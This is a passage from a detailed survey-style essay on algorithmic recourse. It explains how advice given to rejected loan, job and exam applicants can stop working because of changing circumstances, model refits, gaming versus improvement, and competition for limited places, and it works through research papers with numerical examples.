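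Ferrario and Loi propose two ways to limit a lender's promise to honour its explanations. The lender could state conditions in advance, such as that the promise lapses if a public economic index falls below a certain level. Or it could promise to honour only a stated proportion of its explanations. The first option is more useful to an applicant because she can check the index before she spends months following the advice. Under the second, she knows the odds but can't find out whether the lender will honour her own explanation. Ferrario and Loi would allow the lender to combine the two, as long as it is open about the terms. The conditions have to be specific, because a promise that the lender could withdraw whenever its model changed would not protect the applicant.

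A promise would also have to last long enough for the applicant to act. In the example, a quick raise might take weeks, but staying in her job with a smaller raise takes 18 months. A 90-day promise would expire before she could complete the second option, while an 18-month promise could span several retrainings. The period should therefore depend on the recommended action, and lenders might reasonably refuse to promise anything for advice that takes years to follow. A partly comparable case in United States credit law is the counteroffer, in which a lender declines the requested loan but offers one on other terms. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the rules don't require lenders to keep a counteroffer open for any particular time, but recommends stating an expiry date.

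The promise would also have to say what must stay the same. Otherwise the applicant could reach $54,000 by changing jobs and still demand the loan. A lender bound by its promise might also recommend $57,200 to be safe, which would shift part of the burden back to the applicant.

Some lenders already give rejected applicants a plan and invite them to return, but don't promise approval. In 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs launched Path to Apple Card for some of the people whose credit card applications Goldman's algorithm had rejected. The programme could run for four months and included monthly progress updates, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants* (2020). Its suggestions included paying overdue balances and reducing debt. Apple describes the reward for completing the steps as an invitation to reapply.

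Other lenders state the limits of such plans more bluntly. The online lender Upgrade sets goals that take two to six months, but its help page, *What is the Path to Approval program?*, warns that people who complete them may still not get an offer. UFCU's *Credit Coach FAQ* says that completing every step does not guarantee approval, because the credit union will run its usual checks on the new application. Such plans are also becoming a product that lenders can buy. MeridianLink's *Turn declines into future funded loans* (2026) advertises software that gives rejected borrowers a "customized roadmap", monitors their progress and tells them and the lender when they are ready to reapply.

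## Getting a degree before reapplying: a fixed model in a changing world

Even if a lender never retrains its model, its advice can stop working because an applicant's circumstances change while she acts on it. Suppose a lender scores people on the money they have left each month after rent and other living costs, with one point for every $100. An applicant is 2 points short. A training course would raise her pay by $250 a month, which would add 2.5 points. But monthly living costs in her city rise by $50 every quarter, and her pay otherwise stays the same, so she loses half a point per quarter.

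| When she reapplies | Points she needs | Result if she has taken the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 2 | Approval, with 0.5 to spare |
| After one quarter | 2.5 | Approval, with nothing to spare |
| After two quarters | 3 | Rejection, 0.5 short |
| After a year | 4 | Rejection, 1.5 short |

She gets the loan only if she finishes the course and reapplies within one quarter. After a year she needs 4 points, twice as many as on the day of her rejection, although the lender's rule hasn't changed. Methods that guard against retraining add a margin for possible changes in the lender's weights. That margin could still help her, but only by luck, because the methods don't account for her rent when setting its size.

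### How long an action takes

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem using the example of Alice, an applicant whom a lender has rejected and advised to get a degree. A degree takes years, and it starts to affect her salary only after a further delay. The same action can also be worth less later, since someone who studies later in life may face a heavier financial burden and get a smaller raise.

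Causal models for recourse usually leave out such delays. An equation that links salary to savings gives the level that a person's savings eventually reach, but not how long they take to reach it. In an example from *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), a college education improves a person's skills, and skills raise the salary. Someone who wants a higher salary can go to college or take a training course that improves the skills directly. If the model links college strongly to skills, a small change in education has the same effect as a large direct change in skills. A method that looks for the smallest change then recommends college, even if the course would take a fraction of the time. Beretta suspects that such methods generally favour features at the start of long causal chains, because changing them affects many other features.

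His remedy is to add time to the cost:

cost = size of the change + λ × time until it takes effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that college counts as a change of 1 and takes four years, while the course counts as a change of 3 and takes six months. If λ is 1 per year, the total is 5 for college (1 + 4) and 3.5 for the course (3 + 0.5), so the method now recommends the course. If λ is below about 0.57, it still recommends college. The right value of λ depends on how soon the person needs the money.

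An action can also affect the outcome through several causal paths with different delays. Beretta first uses the delay of the slowest path, but that path may contribute little to the outcome. He therefore proposes averaging the delays, weighted by the strength of each path's effect. If 90% of the effect arrives after one year and 10% after ten, the average is 1.9 years. The applicant would have most of the benefit by then, but an applicant who needs all of it to qualify would have to wait the full ten years.

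Some people have a deadline, such as a buyer who wants to move into a house within two months of applying for the loan. For them, Beretta suggests excluding any action that takes too long. This prevents advice they can't follow in time, but it doesn't guarantee that the recommended change will still be large enough when the applicant reapplies.

### What a lender can work out in advance

To study that, De Toni and colleagues keep the model fixed and let people's features change. They also assume that the relation between the features and repayment stays the same, so the lender has no obvious reason to retrain. They treat enrolling and graduating as a single action, θ, that takes full effect when Alice reapplies. If the lender rejects her at time t and she reapplies τ steps later, the problem is:

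minimise E[cost(x̂, x)] over θ, subject to E[h(x̂)] ≥ 1/2

Here x is the list of features she would have at time t + τ if she did nothing, and x̂ is the list she would have after the action and its side effects. The model's score, h, runs from 0 to 1, and the lender approves at 1/2. E is the average over possible futures. Both x and x̂ are future values, so the lender has to predict them.

The researchers assume that each feature follows an equation of the form

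X_i(t) = f_i(its causes at time t or shortly before) + U_i(t)

where U_i(t) is a random influence that nobody observes, such as an illness or an unexpected bonus, and f_i may itself change over time. They then prove three results.

The first concerns advice for one person, such as Alice. The usual causal calculation starts by inferring the unobserved influences on her current features, but those features can't reveal influences that have yet to occur. The lender could assume that today's influences will continue, but this is right only if they never vary. De Toni and colleagues prove that a lender can recover Alice's exact future features after an action only if the future is deterministic. Otherwise, the lender can't calculate the best action for her exactly. It may still find one that works, for example by adding a margin, but it can't be sure that this is the easiest.

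The second result concerns subgroups. Instead of predicting one person's features, a lender can predict the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. De Toni and colleagues prove that the best advice for such a group stays the best if the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and its correlations over time don't change. Individuals in a stationary population still get raises and lose jobs, but the population as a whole looks the same from year to year. (The theorem also assumes that the model never gives two different profiles the same score, which no linear model with two or more features satisfies. The proof for linear models doesn't seem to need this assumption.)

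Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, also note that recommendations assume stationarity, and argue that this is a particular concern in medicine. One of their examples is an app for people with type 2 diabetes, where advice to eat fewer carbohydrates at one moment also affects later blood glucose readings. They recommend modeling those effects before checking the prediction.

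Lending isn't stationary either, since prices rise and interest rates move. De Toni and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single feature that follows

X(t) = αX(t − 1) − ct + noise

where α is the share of the previous value that persists and c is the strength of a downward trend. The lender approves when X is expected to be at least zero. If the applicant starts at x₀ and the noise averages zero, the change she needs after n steps is

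θ(n) = −αⁿx₀ + c × (αⁿ⁻¹ × 1 + αⁿ⁻² × 2 + … + n)

The first term is what remains of her original shortfall, and the second is the accumulated effect of the trend. The table uses invented values, with x₀ = −2 and α = 0.5:

| Steps until she reapplies | No trend (c = 0) | Weak trend (c = 0.1) | Strong trend (c = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
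| 4 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 3.19 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 7.01 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 11.00 |

If the lender tells her at the start to make a change of 2, that change is enough for two steps under the strong trend and ten under the weak one.

Under the weak trend, the required change falls at first, because the applicant's shortfall is partly temporary, and rises only once the trend outweighs her recovery. This is a counterexample to De Toni and colleagues' conclusion that the required change grows with the delay. With no trend, she would nearly qualify after a few steps without doing anything. So even in a stationary world, the best advice for someone having a bad year depends on when she plans to reapply. The theorem about stationarity concerns groups, in which some people's bad years offset other people's good ones.

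The third result is that a fixed safety margin can't protect an applicant against every trend. The proof uses a trend that does nothing until she reapplies and then takes away exactly what she gained. No real economy behaves like this, so the theorem only rules out a universal guarantee. An ordinary trend can also use up a fixed margin, though more slowly. The applicant in the opening example needs 2 points today, and a margin of 2 more points would last exactly a year.

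If the lender also retrains its model, the two kinds of change can add up. For linear models with d features, in which every weight and feature value lies between −k and k, De Toni and colleagues show that the applicant's score moves on average by at most

k√d × (expected change in the weights + expected change in her features)

The formula gives an upper limit on how far her score might fall, not a forecast. It implies that even a lender that kept its model perfectly stable could not set this limit without knowing how much her features would change.

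### Why new advice doesn't solve the problem

De Toni and colleagues argue that even if the lender recalculates its advice when the applicant returns, the new advice will also take time to follow, and her situation will change again in the meantime. Suppose the applicant in the opening example always gets advice that exactly makes up her current shortfall and takes a year to follow. Each year she gains 2 points, loses 2 to rising costs and comes back still 2 points short.

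They call this approach "simply not possible", which is too strong for actions that people can take in small steps. Suppose she can gain one point per quarter by working extra shifts. Making up 2 points takes two quarters, during which she loses 1, and making up that 1 takes another quarter, during which she loses 0.5. Her shortfall halves with each attempt, and she catches up after about a year and several rejections. If the lender had told her at the start that she would need to gain 4 points over the year, she could have applied once. Alice can't do the same with her degree, because half a degree may not raise her salary at all.

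Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, train a system to give advice that should remain valid for a set number of time steps, so that people can delay reapplying, although in their simulations competition from other applicants raises the threshold for acceptance.

### Advice based on a forecast

De Toni and colleagues propose an algorithm that replaces the fixed safety margin with a forecast. It needs a fixed model, the date on which the applicant plans to return, and a statistical model of how people's features change over time. The search works like that of ROAR, which optimizes for the worst plausible retrained model, except that the worst case is a future applicant instead of a future model. The algorithm generates possible versions of the applicant's features on the day she returns (20 in the experiments) and adjusts the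 proposal until it works for all of them or stops improving. The safety margin therefore depends on the lender's forecast. Suppose the lender in the opening example forecasts that the applicant will lose between 0.3 and 0.7 points per quarter. After a year, she would need between 3.2 and 4.8 points, so the lender tells her to gain 4.8. If she loses 0.9 per quarter instead, she needs 5.6 and the advice fails.

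The lender has to rerun the search for each date she might reapply, so it must either ask her when she expects to reapply or give her a schedule, such as "2.5 points by April, 4 by next January." A schedule would at least show her the time limit.

### Testing the advice over 100 steps

In their first experiments, De Toni and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with three features each over 100 time steps. They trained a small neural network on 8,000 of these people, using data from the first step only, and then kept the network fixed. They picked 250 of the other 2,000 people, all of whom the network had rejected, generated advice for them and checked whether it would work at later steps. They repeated the procedure ten times.

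Three of the methods they tested ignore time. One treats the features as independent, one makes causal predictions for each individual and one does so for subgroups. The researchers gave each method a fixed safety margin. As they increased the strength of the trend from zero to a maximum, the advice from these methods failed more often. Larger margins didn't always help, and in the simulation with curved relationships between features, two of the three methods did worse with the larger margin. The time-aware algorithm did better than all three under steady trends, seasonal ones and a mix of both.

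Every method in these comparisons had the true causal equations. The individual causal method still became less reliable when the researchers removed the trend and increased the random variation in people's features, as the first theorem predicts.

The next experiments used three more realistic datasets: US census records (Adult), records of criminal defendants (COMPAS) and simulated loan applicants based on the German credit data. Here the methods had to use approximate equations, which the researchers fitted to data from the first 50 steps. The table shows the share of advice that worked in the loan data, with the larger of two margins for the methods that ignore time:

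| Step | Independent features | Causal, individual | Causal, subgroup | Time-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 91% | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| 60 | 54% | 65% | 60% | 89% |
| 70 | 57% | 66% | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 17% | 24% | 39% | 72% |

At step 50, two of the methods that ignore time did better than the time-aware one, but by step 100 at least three in five of their recommendations failed. The time-aware method's 72% average is uncertain, because the standard deviation across the ten runs was 41 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible for an average of 72%, which suggests that nearly all of the advice worked in some runs and hardly any in others.

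The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In the census data, the time-aware method's advice worked 96% of the time at step 100, while the subgroup method reached 97% with the smaller margin but only 54% with the larger one. In the data on defendants, the time-aware method reached 99% at step 70 but only 78% at step 100, compared with 87% for the subgroup method with the smaller margin. De Toni and colleagues found that their forecast had underestimated the trend. When they gave the algorithm a perfect forecast, all of its advice worked on both the defendant and the loan data. The results for defendants have little practical meaning, because the only feature the experiment let defendants change was their number of prior offences.

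The forecast also changed the recommendations. Loan applicants could change their income and savings, and the researchers had added a downward trend to income. The time-aware method recommended raising income, while the others left it out. In the census data, people could change their education and weekly working hours, and the trend reduced their hours. The subgroup method recommended changing both, but the time-aware method recommended only longer hours. It therefore wouldn't have recommended a degree to Alice, but the time a degree takes played no part in this, because the experiments use the same delay for every action. A lender would have to combine the method with something like Beretta's time cost to weigh a course against a degree.

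More durable advice usually required larger changes, although in the census data it required smaller ones. The researchers chose all of the trends themselves, so the figures show how advice could fail, not how often it fails in lending. De Toni and colleagues explain that banks rarely share their records of people who reapply for loans.

### A second attempt at an exam

Circumstances can change without any trend. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam and learns that she should attend office hours before she retakes it two weeks later. Her ability will be the same, but her sleep and stress may not be. In their model, her score is

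score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Attending office hours adds 1 point, and the pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The student didn't attend office hours and scored 0.

An exact counterfactual keeps everything else about her the same, so it gives her a score of 1 and a certain pass. But on the second attempt, she draws new values for stress and sleep. Her first score was average for someone who hadn't attended, so the best guess is that her ability is average too. Her second score then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, and she passes half the time. The same equations give her chances in other situations:

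| Before the second attempt | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| She attends, and her stress and sleep are exactly as before | 100% |
| She attends, and her stress and sleep vary as usual | 50% |
| She doesn't attend, and her stress and sleep vary as usual | 29% |
| She attends, but is typically more stressed and sleeps less | 14% |

The third row makes it harder to judge advice by its results, because more than a quarter of such students would pass the second time without following it. A university that counted every pass as a success would therefore overrate its office hours. In the last row, average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1, so she loses 2 points, which is more than she gains by attending.

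The university can't tell from her first score whether she was an able student who was stressed and short of sleep, because a less able student who was calm and well rested could have got the same score. If it knew that she was, and that her ability was one standard deviation above average, it would put her chance at 92% under ordinary conditions. (The preprint gives 76% because its calculation includes her ability only once, while its equation includes it twice.)

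### When records from before the advice are enough

A university that has never tracked students who followed its advice has only the results of first attempts. Plečko and colleagues set out when these are enough, in what they call post-recourse stability. It has two conditions:

- The unobserved influences on features that the action doesn't affect stay the same.
- For features that the action does affect, the lasting part of the unobserved influences, such as ability, stays the same. The temporary part, such as sleep, may take a new value, but that value comes from the same distribution as before.

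The second row of the table meets these conditions, but the last row doesn't. The conditions also fail if practice tends to improve people's scores the second time they take a standardised test. They fail in the opening example too, because an applicant who returns after a year faces higher living costs than the people in the lender's records did.

Plečko and colleagues prove that if the conditions hold, students who attend after receiving the advice will have the same distribution of scores as those who attended without it. The university can therefore predict the overall distribution, but not one student's chances. To estimate those, it also needs to know how closely a person's second result follows her first.

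In their first algorithm, the user sets this by choosing a rank correlation (Kendall's tau). The algorithm finds the applicant's percentile among people with the same causes, such as students who also skipped office hours, then draws possible new percentiles and converts them into feature values for someone who has taken the action. At a correlation of 1, she keeps her percentile exactly, and at 0, her old percentile doesn't help predict the new one. The lender can't estimate the correlation from records of first applications, so Plečko and colleagues suggest trying several values to see how much the result changes.

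They tried it on records of 10,459 people who had applied for home equity credit. They looked at rejected applicants who used more than half of their available revolving credit and had paid late on more than 30% of their accounts. The simulated action cut their credit use to 20% and raised the share of accounts never paid late to 85%. As expected, the predictions for a typical applicant spread out as the correlation fell from 1 to 0.7.

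The second half of that action would take a long time. Someone who has paid late on three of ten accounts would have to open ten more and never miss a payment on any of them to reach 85%, unless the old accounts dropped off her record first. The method assumes that her other circumstances stay stable in the meantime, which is much more plausible over the two weeks between exams.

### What before-and-after records add

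A lender can check these assumptions if it has what Plečko and colleagues call recourse data, which are records of the same people before and after they follow its advice. The lender can use these records to estimate how closely people's later results follow their earlier ones and to test whether its model of that relationship fits. If the model doesn't fit, the lender can predict each feature's new value directly from its earlier value and from the earlier and new values of its causes.

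The earlier value helps because it carries information about the lasting influences. For linear models, Plečko and colleagues prove that, with enough data, using it reduces the variance of the prediction error from σ² to

(1 − ρ²)σ²

where ρ is the correlation between the unobserved influences before and after. In the exam example, ρ is 2/3. A prediction that ignores the student's first score has an error variance of 6, and one that uses it has an error variance of 10/3.

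They tested both uses on artificial data modelled on the home equity records. In one version, stability held and the correlation was 2/3. In the other, everyone's percentile after the action was at least as high as before, which violates stability. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs, their test raised false alarms at about the expected rate in the first version and clearly detected the violation in the second. In the second version, the direct method came closest to the true distribution of outcomes. The method that assumed stability did worst, behind even a prediction that ignored people's earlier values.

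A lender can't tell from a failed test what went wrong. Conditions may have changed, the assumed relationship between earlier and later percentiles may have the wrong shape, or two features may have a hidden common cause. The researchers also had no real before-and-after records, so they generated the pairs from equations they had written.

Lenders that run approval programmes for rejected applicants are well placed to collect real ones, since they already follow people's progress. But they would see only the participants. The methods can correct for this if participation depends only on features in the lender's records, such as income. If it also depends on something else, such as determination or a relative who can help with money, the advice will look more effective in the records than it would be for everyone else who receives it.

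## Rejected job applicants: advice that fails because many people follow it

In the cases so far, the model or the applicant's life changed for reasons unrelated to the advice. Advice can also fail because many people follow it. Their records end up in the data that an employer or lender uses to fit its next model, and under that model the changes they made may no longer improve an applicant's chances.

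In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König and colleagues give the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering interviews. Its model has learned that two kinds of people are often worth inviting: those with a master's degree in software engineering, and self-taught programmers who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The company tells one rejected applicant to get the degree and another to make more commits, the saved changes that GitHub counts and displays.

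The degree course teaches people software engineering, so those who complete it are likely to be better qualified. Commits mostly reflect skill that a programmer already has, and some tools generate them automatically every day. An applicant who runs such a tool gets a busier profile without learning anything.

The table uses invented counts to show what happens when many people follow each piece of advice. The company invites everyone in a group if at least half of the group's members in its data are qualified.

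| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Share | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No degree, few commits | 500 | 100 | 20% | Rejection |
| No degree, many commits | 100 | 70 | 70% | Invitation |
| Degree, few commits | 100 | 70 | 70% | Invitation |
| Many commits, after 200 rejected applicants fake them | 300 | 110 | 37% | Rejection |
| Degree, after 200 rejected applicants earn one | 300 | 210 | 70% | Invitation |

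The 200 people who fake their commits are no better qualified than before, so they add only 40 qualified people to the group. The last row assumes that the degree works as well for the people who get it on the company's advice as it did for earlier graduates.

The advice about commits was correct when the company gave it and would have stayed correct if only 66 people had followed it. The 67th person to follow it brings the qualified share below half. The refitted model then also rejects self-taught programmers with real commits, who never asked for advice.

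### Gaming and improvement

Getting the degree is improvement, which changes the outcome the model tries to predict, while faking commits is gaming, which changes only the prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, illustrate the difference with a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Vaccination lowers a visitor's risk of infection, whereas taking cough drops may get the visitor past the model but leaves that risk unchanged.

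The distinction matters if a firm wants to promise to honour its explanations. König and colleagues call a guarantee for advice that doesn't lead to improvement a "binding commitment to misclassification". In the example above, the company would have to interview all 200 people with fake commits, knowing that about 160 of them were unqualified. A promise to people who improve is much easier to keep, because any accurate model should accept them anyway.

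### Three methods and what they require

König and colleagues call a method performatively valid for a group of people if its advice survives its own popularity. The company refits its model on a mixture of old records and records of people who followed the advice. For every profile x in the group, and whatever the proportions of the mixture, the new decision must be at least as good as the old one:

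new decision(x) ≥ old decision(x), where 1 is acceptance and 0 is rejection

The definition assumes that the new model is the best possible one for the mixed data, so it leaves out failures caused by a new random seed or a small sample. The advice to make more commits isn't performatively valid, because it works when 66 applicants follow it but fails when 67 do.

They compare three methods. Each looks for the change that costs the applicant least, but they differ in what the change has to achieve:

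| Method | What it recommends | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual explanation | New feature values | The model accepts them |
| Causal recourse | An action | The model will probably accept the applicant after the action and its side effects |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) | An action | The applicant will probably be qualified after the action |

Causal recourse can still recommend gaming the model, because it is designed to change the model's decision. ICR is designed to improve the real outcome, so it recommends changing only features that cause that outcome. It would never recommend making more commits if they have no effect on skill.

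ICR doesn't require that the current model accept the applicant. In their 2022 paper, König and colleagues argue that this requirement would be redundant if improvement led to acceptance, and would otherwise exclude good options just because the model failed to detect them. The most precise version of ICR uses the applicant's old features and a full causal model to predict how an action will affect her. An ordinary model uses only her new features and may miss the improvement, so König and colleagues propose a separate model for people who reapply, which uses both old and new features.

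### Two ways for advice to undermine itself

Suppose a recruiter knows an applicant's new features and then learns that she acted on the company's advice. König and colleagues prove that the advice is performatively valid if this gives the recruiter no further information about whether she is qualified. In the table, learning this makes no difference for the degree, because 70% of graduates are qualified whether or not they were following advice. For commits, it lowers the estimated chance that she is qualified from 70% to 20%.

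Their main theorem assumes that no hidden factor affects more than one variable. Under this assumption, advice can be performatively invalid only if it changes a variable that the real outcome affects, or if such a variable influences who gets the advice or what it says.

GitHub activity is normally a result of programming skill, so faking commits changes the effect and leaves the skill as it was. In another of their examples, a psychiatric hospital decides each day whether a patient can safely go out, based on a long-term score and a quick examination of the patient's mood that day. Suppose that higher scores mean greater safety, and that the model lets a patient out if the two scores add up to at least zero. A patient with a long-term score of −1 then needs a 1 on the examination. Normally, half of the patients with these scores are safe to go out, which is just enough for the model to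 let them out. Only 16% of those who got their 1 by changing their answers are safe. In any mixture of the two groups, fewer than half are safe, so a refitted model rejects everyone with these scores, however few changed their answers.

An effect can also cause problems even when nobody manipulates it. In a third example, everyone has an unobserved level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55 without a degree, or above 0.45 with one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are.

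The company invites all graduates, because 55% of them are qualified. It rejects people who have no degree and no GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, it makes a difference only for those between 0.45 and 0.55, so 0.1 / 0.55, or 18%, become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the graduates in the data, the share of graduates who are qualified is

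0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 55% = 47.6%

and the refitted model rejects every graduate. (The paper gives 48.4%, which doesn't match its own figures but leads to the same decision.) The degree really did help some people. But the company had used GitHub activity to pick out people with low autonomy, and after the degree nothing in their files set them apart from other graduates.

The company could have foreseen this with a full causal model, which would have put each applicant's chance of becoming qualified at 18%. A simpler version of ICR needs only a diagram of which variables affect which, and relies on averages. It would have put the chance at 55% and recommended the degree.

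Ignoring GitHub activity would also solve the problem, but in this example it would double the company's error rate from 22.5% to 45%.

König and colleagues describe two conditions under which advice that targets only causes is safe even though the model uses effects. One is that the unobserved influences take new values before the person reapplies, as a patient's mood does from day to day. The other is that these influences stay the same, but the person's features reveal as much about them after the action as before. The second condition holds in many simple causal models, including linear ones with added noise.

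### How many people a refitted model accepts

The researchers tested the three methods in five artificial settings and one based on real college admissions data, where the model predicts whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the outcome. They refitted each model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice, then compared how many other followers the old and new models accepted. The table shows the change in percentage points:

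| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse (individual version) | ICR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Linear with added noise, then cubed | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

The original model accepts every counterfactual by definition, but after the refit only about one in five people who followed one in the college setting would get in. The fourth row shows that gaming the model doesn't always lead to rejection after the refit. ICR did better than the theory guarantees, because the last three artificial settings meet neither of the conditions above.

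These drops are probably larger than an employer would see. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the changes suggested by counterfactual explanations and causal recourse were gaming, whereas a real applicant might get a mixture of advice, some of which would help her improve. The researchers also knew the true causal model in the artificial settings, and in the college setting they simulated students' responses with a model fitted to the data.

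### What recourse does to the accuracy of decisions

Lenders and employers also have a stake in what happens when people follow their advice. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) compare a model's error rate with and without recourse at two extremes. In the compliant case, people who follow the advice become like others with the same features. In the defiant case, their chance of a good outcome doesn't change. Fokkema and colleagues avoid calling the defiant case gaming, since people may follow the advice in good faith and still not improve.

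Suppose a lender rejects 100 loan applicants, 10 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 10 mistakes. All 100 then follow the lender's advice, which takes them to the decision boundary, where half of borrowers repay, and the lender approves them. If their chance of repaying rises to match that of other borrowers there (the compliant case), 50 default. If it stays the same (the defiant case), 90 default. Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse always increases the error rate in both cases if the original model was the best possible one and its advice leads exactly to the boundary. In an example with two bell-shaped groups of applicants, the error rate rises from about 12% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case.

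They conclude that recourse is often harmful. This follows for the defiant case, but I find it less convincing for the compliant one, because an error rate treats a correct rejection and a correct approval as equally good. In the example, the number of people able to repay rises from 10 to 50. If the lender loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even on these 100 loans, as it did when it rejected everyone. However, the 50 borrowers who default may be worse off.

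The theorem doesn't apply to poor models, and recourse sometimes reduced errors in the researchers' experiments. On US census data, Wachter and colleagues' 2017 method raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21% to 30%, but lowered that of boosted decision trees from 15% to 5%. The researchers used another model to estimate how these people's outcomes would have changed, because nobody knows the real changes.

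A lender that expects people to follow its advice can raise the cutoff in advance. Suppose it wants to approve people who score at least 60, and it knows that anyone within 5 points of the cutoff will do what it takes to reach it. If it sets the cutoff at 65, the same people get loans as would have without the advice, but those who scored between 60 and 65 have to gain extra points first. Fokkema and colleagues show that this effort achieves nothing if the extra points come from gaming. If they come from improvement, fewer borrowers default, but the applicants bear the burden.

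### When the boundary moves towards the applicants

Recourse can also make a model more lenient. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 rounds of recourse. In each round, 5% of the rejected group followed counterfactual explanations, and they then trained the model further on the new data. The people who followed the explanations were labelled as good cases, although they had only just crossed the decision boundary. This moved the boundary towards those still rejected, so later applicants had less to change.

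This is the opposite of what happened with the fake commits, where the company recorded who was really qualified. A bank that assumes its advice has worked would lend to more and more people who are likely to default. Altmeyer and colleagues also imagine a university that admits more students this way, finds that more of them fail, and stops giving advice, so future applicants lose out because of what earlier ones did.

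In one artificial dataset where good and bad cases overlapped, the final models classified up to nearly 25% of people differently from the original models. The F-score, a measure of accuracy, fell by 5 to 10 points even with the methods that caused the smallest shifts. Those methods look for profiles typical of people the model already accepts, so their advice doesn't create a cluster at the boundary. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest adding a term to the search that accounts for the burden one person's recourse places on others, but they leave open how to measure that burden.

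A lender could also account for people's responses when choosing its model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* describes a procedure that predicts how people will respond to a model, refits the model to the predicted data and repeats this until the model stops changing. On partly artificial loan data, full refits reached that point when people responded weakly to the advice but not when they responded strongly. Refitting in small steps was more stable. The procedure takes the causal model as given, so it doesn't help a lender that can't tell gaming from improvement.

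### More qualified applicants than places

Performative validity assumes a fixed threshold, such as a 50% chance of being qualified. Many employers and universities instead have a fixed number of places. Suppose the company interviews 10 people a month, and 30 rejected applicants get a master's degree and reapply in the same month. Even if all 30 are now excellent engineers and nobody else applies, the company will reject 20 of them.

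Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, measure this with what they call recourse reliability:

reliability = people who reached the last cutoff and got a place / people who reached the last cutoff

In the example, it is 10 / 30, or 33%. They simulated 100 applicants competing for 10 places in each of 50 rounds. Between 8 and 12 new people joined each round, and those who got a place left. The advice was always to reach the last successful score.

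The advice became less reliable over time when each person either followed it exactly or did nothing. Its reliability was close to zero when at least about half of the rejected applicants acted on it and at least nine new people joined each round. Advice that is easier to follow can therefore be less reliable, because more people follow it. In simulations where people made partial progress or overshot, the cutoff sometimes fell because there were fewer newcomers than places. The advice then worked, but people did more than they needed to. The cutoff rarely stayed the same, although the advice assumes that it will.

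Fonseca and colleagues suggest that banks and colleges track how many people reapply and how much they improve, and use this to tell applicants how uncertain the advice is. A university could say, "Last year, 40% of people who made these changes got in."

### Aiming above the last cutoff

Applicants could aim higher than the last cutoff. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tests this with a fixed scoring model and a cutoff that moves to keep the acceptance rate constant. Across four real datasets, including German credit and US income data, telling everyone to reach the old cutoff was hardly better than giving no advice. Higher targets got more rejected people accepted but required more effort. In one test on the income data, raising the limit on how much each person could change from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of rejected people who got in from 10% to 51%, while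 the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. In that test, a single target for everyone worked about as well as personal targets and required an average effort of 0.61.

When the number of places is fixed, each of these successes takes a place from somebody else. If 40% of applicants get in, at most two thirds of the other 60% can succeed later, and only if they replace everyone who was accepted before. Higher targets may still have some value if they lead all the applicants to become better engineers, but if applicants game the criteria instead, the extra effort only changes who gets in.

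Jabbari also lets the decision maker withhold advice from some people who would probably fail anyway. In one artificial dataset, this cut the average effort by a third and barely changed how many people succeeded. But in US census data, the method gave advice to 84% of the eligible men and only 67% of the eligible women, although both groups could have reached the old cutoff. A company that used this method would be deciding who gets to compete, and applicants might never know they had been left out.

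Ceccon and colleagues trained a system to give durable advice. It sets one target score for everyone rejected in a round, then looks for changes that would bring each person to that score. The simulated applicants can fail to make a change, delay reapplying or give up after repeated rejections.

The system's training rewards it both for reliable advice and for the share of people who manage to follow the advice and reapply. If only reliability counted, the system could score perfectly by telling everyone to win a programming championship, since the few who managed it would all be accepted. The researchers report a better balance between the two goals than earlier methods achieved. They describe the advice as guaranteed for a set number of rounds, but the evidence comes from simulated applicants, and a real labour market could change in ways that the simulation doesn't include.

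### Should advice be limited to improvement?

Limiting advice to improvement would take away some people's easiest options. A master's degree can take years, and some applicants can't afford one or need a job now.

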